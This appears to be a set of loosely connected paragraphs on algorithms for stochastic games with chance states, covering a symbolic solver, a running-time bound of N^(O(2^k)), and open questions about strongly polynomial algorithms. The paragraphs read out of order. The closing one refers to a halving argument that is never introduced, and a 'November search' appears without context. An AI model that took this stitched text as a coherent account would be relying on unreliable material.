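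The algorithm runs the solver for k − 1 chance states on the game with x left as a symbol, because the running time of bisection on x would depend on the number of digits. Every number the solver computes has the form a·x + b, and the value of x matters only when the solver compares such a number with zero. At each comparison, the algorithm solves the game with x set to −b/a, which shows whether the true x is larger or smaller. The symbolic run continues on the correct branch and ends with optimal strategies.

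Each comparison can require a complete run of the solver for k − 1 chance states, so adding a chance state roughly squares the running time. The total is N^(O(2ᵏ)) operations, where N is the size of the game graph, essentially the number of states plus the number of arrows between them. This bound holds for discounted and average payoffs, and it is strongly polynomial for a fixed k. But with ten chance states, the exponent is about a thousand times as large as with none.

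If the only aim is to reach a target, other algorithms, such as Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen's version of value iteration, depend much less on k. Lu and colleagues' bound, however, covers arbitrary payoffs and probabilities.

The November search settles the main question for Condon's original games with fair coins. Their input contains no long numbers, so a bound that is polynomial in the input's length is also polynomial in the number of vertices. It is still unknown whether two-player games with arbitrarily many chance states have a strongly polynomial algorithm when the payoffs, the probabilities and γ can have any number of digits.

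The halving argument still works with chance moves, because averages over next states satisfy the same inequalities, but the proof no longer gives a polynomial bound on the number of halvings. The totals now depend on products of probabilities, and k chance states with two outcomes each allow 3ᵏ different products, about 3.5 billion for k = 20. The list of numbers that make up the totals can therefore be exponentially long.
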